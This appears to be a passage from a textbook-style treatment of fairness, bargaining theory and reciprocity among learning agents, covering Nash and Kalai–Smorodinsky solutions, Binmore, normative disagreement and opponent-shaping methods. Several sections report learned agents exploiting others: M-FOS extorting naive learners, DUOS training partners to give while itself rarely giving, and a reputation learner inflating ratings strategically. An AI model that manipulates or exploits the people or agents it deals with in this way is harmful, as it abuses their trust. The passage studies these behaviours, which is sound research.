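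The obvious fix is a utility function that never rises when somebody loses. Maximin has this property, and so does Wei and colleagues' formula when payoffs are positive, whatever the value of ρ. But an agent with such a utility function accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers it almost nothing. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tend not to punish free riders. The envious responder got 3.3 out of 10 because it was willing to destroy an unfair gain, and the same willingness preserved the commons in the 2018 experiments. Levelling down can be defended as a threat that, if it works, seldom has to be carried out. This defence holds for an ultimatum game in which the proposer knows the responder's α, but it is much weaker for learning agents, which discover the threat by being punished.

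A designer can also make a mistake similar to levelling down when choosing a measure. For Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues selected settings once by total return and once by Nash welfare, a geometric average that rewards even division. For their inequity-averse agents with look-ahead, selecting by total return gave 271 apples, with 0.3 for the worst-off agent, while selecting by Nash welfare gave 209, with 27 for the worst-off. This is not strictly levelling down, because the poorest agent gained a great deal. But a control whose agents ignored one another reached 302 apples, with 31 for the worst-off, so both the group and its poorest member could have had more.

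## Fairness as a division that different agents can accept

Comparing what two agents received requires measuring both amounts on one scale. Bargaining theorists instead look for an agreement that the parties could accept, given what each would have without one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Braithwaite argued in his 1954 lecture that many questions about distributive justice have the same form as bargaining problems.

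### Four answers to one bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of the pairs of utilities that two agents can reach by agreeing and the pair they get if they fail to agree (the disagreement point). Suppose A and B get (0, 0) without an agreement, with A's utility listed first. They could agree on (0, 6), (4, 5) or (10, 0), or on a lottery between these. The Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither agent can gain without the other losing, then runs in straight segments from (0, 6) to (4, 5) to (10, 0). Moving along it, B loses 0.25 for each unit A gains up to (4, 5), and about 0.83 per unit after that.

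| Rule | What it looks for | Its choice here |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest sum of utilities | (10, 0) |
| Nash | the largest product of the two gains over no agreement | about (5, 4.17) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the same fraction, for each agent, of the most it could gain | about (5.81, 3.49) |
| Egalitarian | equal gains over no agreement, as large as possible | about (4.55, 4.55) |

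All four choices lie on the stretch beyond (4, 5), where B gets (50 − 5a)/6 if A gets a. B loses less than 1 there for each unit A gains, so the sum keeps rising until A gets 10 and B gets nothing. The product a(50 − 5a)/6 is largest at a = 5. A could gain at most 10 and B at most 6, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires B to get 0.6 times what A gets, which leaves each with about 58% of its maximum. The egalitarian rule gives both the same amount, so a = (50 − 5a)/6, which gives a = 50/11.

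In the giving game, all four rules lead to (2, 2) because the two agents are in identical positions, so the discussion so far has not required a choice among the rules.

### What separates the rules

The utility numbers in standard game theory represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences among lotteries, and they have no natural unit. If we double all of B's numbers, they still represent the same preferences. The frontier then runs through (0, 12), (4, 10) and (10, 0). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose the same agreements as before, with B's number doubled. But the utilitarian rule switches to (4, 10), which was (4, 5) in the old units, and the egalitarian rule switches to (6.25, 6.25), which was (6.25, 3.125). The change of units alone makes B better off under the utilitarian rule and worse off under the egalitarian rule.

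Only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules therefore need utilities to be comparable between agents. This matters for artificial agents, because an engineer can multiply an agent's reward by ten without changing which policy is best for it. But because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't depend on the units of utility, they couldn't account for the difference if B needed its 6 to survive and A wanted its 10 for amusement.

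Nash proved in 1950 that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* sets out. The outcome must be on the Pareto frontier. If the problem looks the same with the agents swapped, they must get the same payoff. Changing an agent's units of utility must not change the agreement. Removing options that the rule did not choose must not change its choice, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

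The example shows how the proof works. We divide A's utilities by 5 and B's by 4.17, so that the Nash outcome becomes (1, 1). The stretch of frontier beyond (4, 5) now lies on the line where the two utilities add up to 2, and every other available outcome is on or below that line. If the agents could reach every outcome on or below the line, the problem would be symmetric and they would have to choose (1, 1). Some of those outcomes are out of reach, but (1, 1) is still available, so by the last condition the agents must still choose it. Undoing the division gives (5, 4.17).

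Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last condition in 1975. Suppose the agents lose every option that gives A more than 6. The Nash choice does not change. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's maximum falls from 10 to 6, the same as B's, and the choice moves from (5.81, 3.49) to (4.55, 4.55), even though the first division is still available. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether an outcome that nobody would choose can support a claim to a larger share. People often argue as if it could ("I could have had 10"), but B may fairly ask why such an outcome should reduce its share.

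In return, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids a flaw in Nash's, which can leave an agent worse off when the options improve in its favor. If an option of (10, 4) is added to the original problem, B can get at least as much as before at every level of utility for A, and neither agent's maximum changes. Yet the Nash outcome moves to (10, 4), where B gets slightly less than its old 4.17. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves to (7.5, 4.5), so B gains.

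The disagreement point can matter as much as the rule. If A could get 2 on its own, the Nash outcome would shift from (5, 4.17) to (6, 3.33). The shift would be the same whether A's fallback came from honest work or from a threat to B.

### Gauthier: morality as a rational bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tried to derive morality from what rational, self-interested people would agree to. Gauthier held that the right agreement minimizes the largest relative concession, which is the share of its possible gain that a party gives up. At the Nash outcome in the example, A gives up 50% and B gives up 31%, so A has a complaint. At (5.81, 3.49), both give up 42%. With two parties, Gauthier's rule gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but Gauthier showed that the rule and that solution can differ with three or more.

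Gauthier also restricted the disagreement point by ruling out fallbacks that a party had secured by making the other worse off. That deals with the worry about threats, but it puts a moral judgement into the theory before any bargaining starts. Another objection is that rational bargainers may not care about relative concessions. In the best-known model of alternating offers, two equally patient parties who can reply quickly end up close to the Nash solution.

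Agents also need a reason to keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it. Gauthier argued that a rational person would adopt a disposition to keep fair agreements with others who share it, even when cheating would be advantageous. To argue this, he had to revise the standard account of rationality. Binmore, the critic of Fehr and Schmidt's model, built a rival theory that keeps the standard account.

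### Binmore: fairness as a way of choosing an equilibrium

Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, argues that fairness evolved to solve the equilibrium selection problem that repeated dealings create. A group that can't settle on one of its many efficient equilibria wastes food and effort on quarrels. He claims that our foraging ancestors had no leaders to decide for them, so almost any shared rule was better than none. On this view, fairness helps people coordinate on one equilibrium, as the convention of driving on the left does.

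A great strength of this argument is that it requires so little of people. A rule that required them to act against their own interests would tend to die out, but a fairness rule that only selects among equilibria never does, so it can last without altruism or an outside enforcer. Fairness helps determine which of the feasible balances of power a group will live under, but it doesn't replace power. Binmore notes that members of foraging societies hoard food in secret when they think they can get away with it, and share mostly because the others would punish them if they didn't.

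Binmore also suggests how the rule could have evolved in small steps. Vampire bats are likely to die if they fail to feed for about sixty hours, and they share blood with roostmates that have shared with them. This sharing works as insurance, and an animal that doesn't know whether it will be lucky tomorrow has a reason to favour terms that are tolerable for the unlucky. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice from an "original position", in which they don't know who they will be in society. Binmore thinks that human fairness norms have this structure, and that the structure grew out of insurance. Imagining oneself as unlucky is a step towards imagining oneself as somebody else. In his account, this kind of imagining began in families, because kinship already gave each member a rate at which to weigh a relative's welfare against their own (one-eighth for a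 full cousin), and people later extended the habit to strangers.

Someone choosing from behind the veil has to compare A's utility with B's. For Binmore, culture provides the exchange rate through "social indices". Without outside enforcement, he argues, the fair outcome gives each party a gain in proportion to its index. If A's index is twice B's, A gets 6.25 and B gets 3.125 in the worked example, rather than 4.55 each. With an outside enforcer, the outcome is utilitarian, and a higher index counts against its holder. On this account, the structure of fairness is universal but the shares vary from place to place, which would explain both why far-apart foraging societies all share meat on egalitarian terms and why later societies disagree so much about who deserves what.

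The economist Robert Sugden, replying to the lecture, doubted that anyone needs the original position. When two cars reach a crossroads, the one that arrives first goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and they come to regard breaches as unfair for the same reason. The rule probably spread because it is easy to learn and apply, and a hypothetical bargain plays no part in it. Binmore agreed that norms grow by gradual cultural evolution but insisted that Rawls had noticed something real about the fairness norms among them. That doesn't really answer the objection, because the crossroads is decent evidence that a group can select an equilibrium, and later call it fair, without any bargaining structure. Sugden's example still supports the broader claim that fairness helps groups select an equilibrium.

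In *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy*, Ślepowroński (2025) grants Binmore's evolutionary account of fairness and considers what would follow from it. Binmore would like the original position to guide large-scale reform, but he doesn't compare fairness with other ways people coordinate, such as prices, hierarchy, reputation and law. Such reform would also extend the habits of small groups to whole societies, which Binmore himself repeatedly warns against. Ślepowroński suggests using fairness for local matters and other devices for the rest.

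Binmore's social indices are a more serious difficulty because they reflect the existing power structure, whereas Rawls designed the original position to keep status and power out of judgements of justice. A group that has been poor and powerless for generations may have a low index, in which case the "fair" division will give it little. Binmore would say that he is describing fairness and not recommending anything. That position is consistent, but a designer who copied the rule into artificial agents would be recommending it.

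### When each agent brings its own rule

Binmore's device works only if both parties use the same standard of comparison. Members of one culture may have learned the same standard, but two AI agents from different companies may not have. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, imagining developers who train their agents separately and then let them meet. They call it normative disagreement when the agents have learned to pursue different welfare functions, such as the sum of the two agents' utilities and the smaller of those utilities.

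This problem doesn't usually arise in ordinary social dilemmas because most are symmetric: whenever (a, b) is possible, so is (b, a). Agents that follow different impartial rules can then accept the same equal outcome, as in the giving game. To remove the symmetry, Stastny and colleagues changed a well-known coordination game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach they get (4, 1), if both choose Stravinsky they get (2, 2), and if they choose differently they get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, and a fair coin toss between them gives the largest product of average payoffs, which are (3, 1.5). Each option is supported by a reasonable principle, so two agents that follow different principles may choose different concerts and get nothing.

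They used repeated versions of this game and of the prisoner's dilemma, along with Coins and an asymmetric variant of it. In the variant, two coins appear at once. Both agents must step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and only the agent of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total payoff but favours one agent. A rule that also gives weight to equality lets the other agent take its disagreement coin now and then.

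In one of their two learning methods, a form of tit for tat for complex games, the agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a punishing policy that it switches to when it detects defection. The other method, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function but takes into account how an agent's own updates will affect what its partner learns. In the prisoner's dilemma and ordinary Coins, agents trained separately still cooperated. In the asymmetric games, they did somewhat worse when they followed the same welfare function and generally much worse when they followed different ones. In asymmetric Coins, the tit-for-tat agents also punished some acts that served another impartial rule, because they mistook them for defection.

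Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. If its partner seems to be following a different function, this "norm-adaptive" agent draws again from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in that set. They scored each pairing so that 0 means cooperation has failed and 1 means the best possible result under one of the welfare functions. In asymmetric Coins, an agent that only maximised the sum of payoffs scored 0.12 with one that also penalised inequality. Making the inequality-averse agent adaptive raised the score to 0.69, and making the other agent adaptive raised it to 0.91. When the two functions were swapped between the roles, the same mismatch scored 0.92, probably because each agent was then following the function that favoured its partner.

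However, flexible agents can be exploited. In the concert game, an agent that accepts either concert will end up at Stravinsky with a partner that accepts only Stravinsky, and will get 2 instead of the 4 it might have had. Each developer would therefore like to field a stubborn agent against a flexible one, but two stubborn agents that insist on different concerts get nothing, so the developers are in effect playing Chicken. Stastny and colleagues argue that this tradeoff remains even if the agents can talk. Their experiments also made things somewhat easy for the adaptive agents, which knew each other's rewards and chose from only two welfare functions.

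### Accepting an unfair division without rewarding it

The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed instead that an agent accept a division it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than what the agent considers that side's fair share.

His example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The agents can read each other's source code, so they can commit to a plan. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). Suppose the second agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which gives (9, 14). The first agent would get more than the 8 from mutual defection, but an agent known to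 accept this offer would never get a better one, so the first agent should refuse.

Suppose, though, that the other agent honestly thinks (11, 13) is fair and your (12, 12) is greedy. (The numbers are only illustrative, since 13 is slightly out of reach in this game when you have 11.) Giving in would reward agents for holding standards of fairness that favor them. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because the other agent gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you, so it gains nothing from its different standard. The other agent can accept for the same reason, because you get less than the 11 it thought you were due. Both of you still get more than 8. Yudkowsky suggests preparing a list of such fallbacks, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), each less fair to you and worse for the other agent than the one before. If the two agents' lists have no outcome in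 common, both get the no-agreement result.

One commenter on the post proposed a simpler rule under which each agent gets the share that the other considers fair for it. If A holds out for the Kalai–Smorodinsky division in the worked example and B for the egalitarian one, A gets 4.55 and B gets 3.49. Yudkowsky's version gives them a little less. But under the simpler rule, an agent's payoff doesn't depend on how much it leaves the other, so even a slightly spiteful agent can leave the other very little without losing anything itself. A small penalty fixes this. If both sides then keep reducing their penalties, the two proposals converge.

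*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes this idea as non-exploited bargaining. Each player has a set of outcomes it considers non-exploitative. Whatever the others do, the player must have some response that puts the outcome in this set, and the acceptable responses must vary smoothly enough with the others' actions. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the players' sets overlap, and the procedure picks an outcome in the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for every player.

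In one of its examples, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player, but each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give itself 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each player insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. If both end up with u, then u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), which gives about 0.77. So two agents who both claim slightly too much still keep about three-quarters of the value of cooperation.

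None of this determines what is fair. Because utilities have no common scale, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution that gives the fair point, which leaves open the choice among the four bargaining rules. An agent can still try to gain by announcing an extreme standard of fairness as a threat. The formal version also protects only players who object to unfair outcomes. If one player is content with any outcome in which it cooperates, many outcomes tie for best and the procedure picks one arbitrarily, possibly one in which the other player exploits it. Commenters also discussed a problem that arises in populations. If a few agents accept poor terms, others gain by demanding those terms from everyone, unless the penalties are steep enough to make this unprofitable.

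### Coin flips and turns

Sometimes no equal division exists. In a symmetric concert game with payoffs of (3, 2) if both players choose Bach and (2, 3) if both choose Stravinsky, one player must get less. If they follow a coin toss that both can see, each gets 2.5 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the result, because a player who goes to a concert alone gets nothing. The final payoffs still differ by 1 after the toss, so inequity aversion applied to those payoffs gives no reason to prefer the coin to giving one player its favourite, although most people would call the coin fairer.

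However, equal chances aren't always a good substitute for a division. In the worked example, tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 6) gives the agents averages of 5 and 3, half of their respective maximums. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent 58% of its maximum with no gamble. Equal chances can also give unequal expected gains. In the asymmetric concert game, a fair coin gives one player twice as much as the other on average.

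Turn-taking applies the same idea over time. Binmore considers a couple who get payoffs of 2 and 1 from a boxing match and 1 and 2 from the ballet. If they alternate, each averages 1.5, and by the folk theorem the arrangement is stable for patient players. Whoever gets their preferred outing first has a small advantage. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are about 15.3 and 14.7, so it would be sensible to toss a coin for the first turn.

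A public lottery could also have decided who pulled the lever in Escape Room. Drawing three of the five agents each episode would have kept the full total of 17 and given each agent 3.4 per episode on average. A selfish agent that loses the draw could still refuse to pull and get 0 instead of −1. If its refusal ends the lottery for good, pulling is worthwhile when −1 + 3.4γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 0, which holds for any discount factor γ above about 0.23.

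## Reciprocity as a strategy that agents can learn

In the lever lottery, the prospect of later draws gives selfish agents a reason to pull. Reciprocity, which means answering help with help and harm with harm, gives them the same kind of reason to cooperate. It is direct when A's treatment of B depends on how B has treated A, and indirect when it depends on how B has treated others. Direct reciprocity needs repeated meetings, while indirect reciprocity needs some way for news of B's conduct to reach A. Neither needs any concern for the partner. (People also reciprocate because they think a kind intention deserves a kind reply, which the section on intention discusses.)

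### Tit for tat in the giving game

Suppose that B plays tit for tat, giving first and then copying A's last move, and that after each round there is a chance γ of another. A gift from A costs A 1 now and brings back 3 if there is a next round. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for A's choices, with 1 for giving and 0 for refusing. A's expected total is then

$$3 + (3\gamma - 1)\left(g_1 + \gamma g_2 + \gamma^2 g_3 + \dots\right)$$

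The first 3 is B's opening gift, which A gets whatever it does. If γ is at least 1/3, the bracket 3γ − 1 is not negative, so no plan, whether refusing once, every other round or forever, beats giving in every round. The same holds for B, so two agents playing tit for tat are in equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger.

The formula also shows that when γ is above 1/3, giving is A's best move against a tit-for-tat partner *even just after that partner has refused*. A selfish A therefore has no reason to carry out the retaliation that deters B from refusing. Tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, meaning that following it isn't always in an agent's interest after one of them has refused to give.

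Something will go wrong if agents make mistakes. Here both play tit for tat, and A refuses by accident in round 2:

| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives | gives | 2, 2 |
| 2 | refuses by mistake | gives | 3, −1 |
| 3 | gives | refuses | −1, 3 |
| 4 | refuses | gives | 3, −1 |

The alternation continues until one of the agents makes another mistake. Until then, each agent's payoff averages 1 per round instead of 2. The next mistake may restore mutual giving or lead to mutual refusal. If accidental gifts are as likely as accidental refusals, each agent gives only half the time in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. Forgiving variants of tit for tat, covered in the next section, fix this problem.

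### Why independent learners stop giving

An engineer can program tit for tat in a line or two, but getting learning agents to arrive at it is harder. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes strategies in a way that helps explain why. Each agent has a chance p of giving after its partner gave and a chance q of giving after its partner refused. Tit for tat has p = 1 and q = 0. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the agent reciprocates.

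Suppose A gives in a fraction x of rounds and B gives in a fraction q + rx, where q is how often B gives if A never does and r is B's degree of reciprocity. A's average payoff in the giving game is then 3(q + rx) − x, so giving more often raises A's payoff only if r is above 1/3. But agents that start with random strategies are as likely to answer a gift with a refusal as with a gift, so r is around 0 on average. A therefore does better by giving less, and so does B. Once gifts are rare, both agents have few chances to learn what reciprocating would earn.

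*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that independent learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on mutual defection with high probability, even when they knew exactly which small change to their own strategy would most increase their payoff. The paper calls such agents naive learners. Each one calculates as if the other agent's strategy were fixed. If agent A started to reciprocate, agent B would learn to cooperate, and A would gain from that. A naive learner misses this gain because it comes only after B has learned.

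### Shaping what the partner learns

The method in that paper, LOLA, puts the missing effect into the calculation. Let θ_A and θ_B be the two agents' strategy parameters and V_A and V_B their expected total payoffs. A LOLA agent assumes that B is about to take one naive learning step of size η, and picks θ_A to do well after that step:

$$V_A(\theta_A,\ \theta_B + \Delta\theta_B), \qquad \Delta\theta_B = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

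For a small step, this is approximately A's current payoff plus a second term, the change in B's strategy multiplied by A's gain per unit of that change. A can influence the second term because B's step depends on what B expects to earn against A. If A gives more often to a giver than to a refuser, B's next step moves towards giving, and A benefits. The second term therefore rewards A for reciprocating, even though A's payoffs include no explicit reward for reciprocity.

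Two LOLA agents learned something close to tit for tat in the prisoner's dilemma. After one agent defected and the other cooperated, the defector most often cooperated in the next round and the other agent defected. Foerster and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods in which programmers coded the reciprocity by hand. The contrast is fair, although they did build into LOLA the idea that a partner learns.

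An agent using LOLA needs its partner's payoffs and strategy parameters, though it can estimate the parameters by fitting a model to the partner's actions. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) proposes a correction and describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return.

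*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced a later method, M-FOS, which drops the explicit model of how the partner learns. The agent treats each match as one move in a larger game. It chooses a strategy before each match, sees how the partner has changed afterward, and trains to maximize its total payoff over many matches. Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating often enough, then alternated between defecting outright and playing a strategy close to extortion.

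Extortion here means a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. Suppose that in the giving game A returns a gift with probability 5/7 and never gives after a refusal. Each gift from B lowers B's payoff by 1 and brings back 15/7 on average, so B does best by always giving. B then averages 8/7 per round, while A averages 16/7. Over a long game, A gets exactly twice as much as B whatever B does. An agent can extort a patient partner with any probability of returning a gift between 1/3 and 1. The closer the probability is to 1/3, the more of the gain the extortioner keeps. At a probability of 1, the strategy becomes tit for tat and the payoffs are equal.

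M-FOS found this kind of strategy when it faced an opponent that could see its next policy and work out a near-best reply. Payoffs were years in prison, and mutual cooperation gave each player one year. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that M-FOS averaged 0.71 years even against this opponent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, records that both LOLA's tit for tat and M-FOS's extortion surprised the researchers.

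Two copies of M-FOS did cooperate after training that began with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. When its objective was the average payoff of both players, M-FOS also led weaker partners to full cooperation without exploiting them. The foundation notes that some people respond to extortion by hurting themselves to hurt the extortioner, much as responders reject low offers in the ultimatum game. The researchers who developed M-FOS did not see this behavior in the agents it exploited.

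In simple games, M-FOS still had privileged access to its opponent's policy. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that access too. Its agent, DUOS, has its own payoff table and a record of both players' actions and its own payoffs. After each match, a second network, which is the learning rule, uses this record to change the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. Lee and colleagues trained this network over many simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random strategy, and then froze it.

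When DUOS played a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both began by cooperating about half the time. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues reran the matches with DUOS's strategy frozen after the first match, the naive learner's cooperation fell to 14.1%. So DUOS had trained its partner to cooperate through the way it kept changing its strategy.

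A learner that almost always gives to a partner that seldom gives back is not in a reciprocal relationship in any ordinary sense. DUOS did, however, reach mutual cooperation with a copy of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds. Lee and colleagues describe this as reciprocation, but they credited both copies with the pair's average payoff whenever DUOS trained against itself, which was 40% of the time in the basic training. This team reward partly built in the cooperation between copies. DUOS learned to exploit naive learners by training on its own payoff.

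DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament despite earning less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. Lee and colleagues compare this to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which tit for tat won without outscoring any opponent in an individual match. The method did less well in Coins, where the discovered rule was ordinary reinforcement learning, with no sign of shaping.

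### Populations that learn at different speeds

All these methods make the learner more sophisticated, but Wolfe and Plotkin kept their learners simple and changed the population. They simulated 2,500 agents with random starting values of p and q in a giving game where the giver loses half as much as the recipient gains. Each agent played against all the others, then moved its strategy slightly in the direction that would most increase its average payoff. That direction was its only information about its partners.

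The agents ended up always refusing to cooperate when they all learned at the same rate. When some learned up to 39 times faster than others, the population ended near a forgiving form of tit for tat, with payoffs close to the best possible.

In both populations, agents at first became less forgiving, until hardly any of them gave after a refusal, and most also became unwilling to return gifts. But slow learners that started as strong reciprocators had changed little by the time gifts became rare. From then on, an agent's response to a gift had almost no effect on its payoff, so these slow learners kept their tendency to reciprocate. They later made it worthwhile for the others to reciprocate.

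Wolfe and Plotkin prove that once forgiveness has reached its minimum, each partner pushes an agent to reciprocate more if the partner's degree of reciprocity is above the cost of a gift divided by its value, and less if it is below. In the giving game, where this ratio is 1/3, the push from a partner with reciprocity s on an agent that always refuses to give is proportional to (3s − 1)(s + 1). Strong reciprocators have more influence on an agent that already reciprocates, because the two can sustain longer runs of mutual giving.

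In a population where some agents return half of all gifts and the rest never give (ignoring the tiny rate of accidental gifts), each half-reciprocator pushes a constant refuser up by 0.75 and each non-giver pushes it down by 1. If more than 4/7 of the agents are half-reciprocators, the total push is upwards even for a constant refuser, and by the theorem everyone moves to tit for tat. Each half-reciprocator pushes a perfect reciprocator up by 3 instead of 0.75. If fewer than 1/4 of the agents are half-reciprocators, the total push is downwards even for a perfect reciprocator, and everyone ends in constant refusal. Between 1/4 and 4/7, the theorem does not determine the outcome.

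The tit-for-tat half of the theorem also holds only if forgiveness stays at its minimum, but once agents are reciprocal enough, forgiving becomes advantageous and forgiveness rises. Neither simulated population met either condition when it first reached the unforgiving stage. The equal-rate population later met the condition for constant refusal, while the mixed one began to forgive before it had met the condition for tit for tat. The theorem therefore explains well what pulls a population toward constant refusal or tit for tat, but the evidence that the mixed population succeeds comes from simulation.

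The designers supplied a space of strategies that includes tit for tat, but they did not write reciprocity into the rewards. The random start put some agents near tit for tat, and learning then determined whether those agents lost their reciprocity or spread it. Population size also mattered, and outcomes were mixed with only ten agents. In a large population, small random disturbances in learning could replace the variation in speed, but an isolated pair still ended in defection with them. Two companies' agents negotiating with each other are more like the isolated pair than the large population.

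### Building in the switch

A designer who doesn't want to depend on any of this can program the retaliation and leave the rest to learning. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, do this for an agent that sees the state of the game, its own reward and its partner's actions, but not its partner's reward. The agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its possible actions. It then puts itself in the partner's place and uses its *own* value estimates to judge what the partner would get:

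$$Q^{C}(s, a_i, a_j) = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q_i(s, \hat a_j, a_i)$$

Here a_i is the agent's action, a_j is the partner's, and â_j is the partner's predicted response. The two actions are swapped in the second term. An agent that maximises this total acts like an altruist with weight α, except that it guesses the partner's payoffs from its own. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a hostile policy, and the agent learns both policies.

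A fixed rule chooses between the cooperative and hostile policies. The agent keeps a running total of how much the partner's actions have reduced its payoff compared with cooperation. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a set number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. The agent learned only the two policies, while its designers wrote the rule that makes it reciprocate.

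In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, the agent without the switch earned 0.7 against an ordinary selfish learner, which earned 3.7. With the switch, the two earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with a combined 2 for two selfish learners. The agent needed no prior training for this. Morri and colleagues also had success with two copies of the agent that had different payoffs, provided both ranked the outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma in the same order. An agent that puts itself in its partner's place but keeps its own values will presumably be misled if the partner wants something quite different out of the game.

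The switch was less useful in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where agents can zap each other out of play for five rounds. Two selfish learners had a combined score of 14, compared with 18 for a selfish learner and the purely cooperative agent, and 16 for a selfish learner and the switching agent. These are averages over five runs and their error ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain. It is plausible, though, because the switching agent's hostile policy included a lot of zapping, and an agent that is out of play cannot clean. Retaliation is easiest to aim when there is only one partner, and Morri and colleagues leave larger groups for later work.

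### Reputation

Indirect reciprocity lets agents cooperate even if they never meet the same partner twice. Suppose A gives to B and, with probability w, A's next partner hears of the gift and rewards A with another. A's gift brings back 3w on average, so A gains by giving when w is above 1/3 and A is patient. The condition has the same form as in direct reciprocity, except that the chance that the next partner hears of the gift replaces the chance of meeting the same partner again.

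The harder problem is deciding what should count as good conduct. The simplest rule gives an agent a good name for giving and a bad name for refusing. If B never gives to anyone and A refuses B for that reason, A gets a bad name too. This penalty for punishing B makes the rule unstable. Better rules also depend on the recipient's reputation. Under "stern judging", refusing an agent with a bad name earns a good name, and giving to it earns a bad one.

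Reciprocity is hard to learn because the reward for a gift arrives late and through other agents. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the giving game in which the donor chooses any amount from nothing to a full gift, and the recipient then publicly rates the donor. The learner uses these public events to model how each other agent gives and rates. Within these models, it traces how its gift affects the recipient's rating, how that rating affects its reputation, and how its reputation affects what later donors give it. It can then calculate how a small change in its generosity, or in the ratings it gives, would affect its total reward.

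In the main test, the other agents either always refused to give or cooperated conditionally, giving more when both they and their partner had good reputations. The learner reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation. Standard learning methods, which treat the chain as noise, learned to give almost nothing to anyone. When Lin and colleagues let each pair meet only once, leaving reputation as the only channel, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the full-cooperation payoff. It still gave more to some partners than to others, but it now rated everyone the same. A good part of the payoff in the main test therefore came from direct reciprocity.

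No term in the learner's reward favoured reciprocity, so the learner discovered for itself that reputation was worth having. But the agents around it followed fixed rules that Lin and colleagues had written, and those rules already rewarded good conduct, so the result doesn't show whether learners can create such rules. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners with public reputations failed to reach cooperation from scratch unless the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward.

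The learner also behaved well only for strategic reasons. It did best by raising the reputations of conditional cooperators so that they would give more, which gave it a reason to rate them highly whether or not they deserved it. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern judges, it learned to defect against partners in good standing to get the highest payoff.

### Working out what kind of agent the partner is

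Tit for tat responds to the last move alone, so it treats an accident, a selfish refusal and a justified punishment alike. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that tries to infer which it has seen. Their Bayesian Reciprocator has the utility

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j\, B_{ij}$$

where R is material payoff and B_ij is agent i's degree of belief that agent j has the same kind of utility function as itself. It is altruism with a weight that depends on the evidence. In the giving game, giving changes the agent's utility by −1 + 3B, so it gives when B is above 1/3. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start B at 0.5, which means the agent gives to strangers.

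One example of this updating uses the same payments as the giving game, but the players take turns. Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice is a Reciprocator, a 25% chance that she is selfish and a 25% chance that she is an unconditional altruist. He also assumes that players act by mistake 2.5% of the time. Alice moves first and refuses to give, which only a selfish player would do on purpose. By Bayes' rule, the probability Bob assigns to her being a Reciprocator falls to about 4.8%, so he refuses too.

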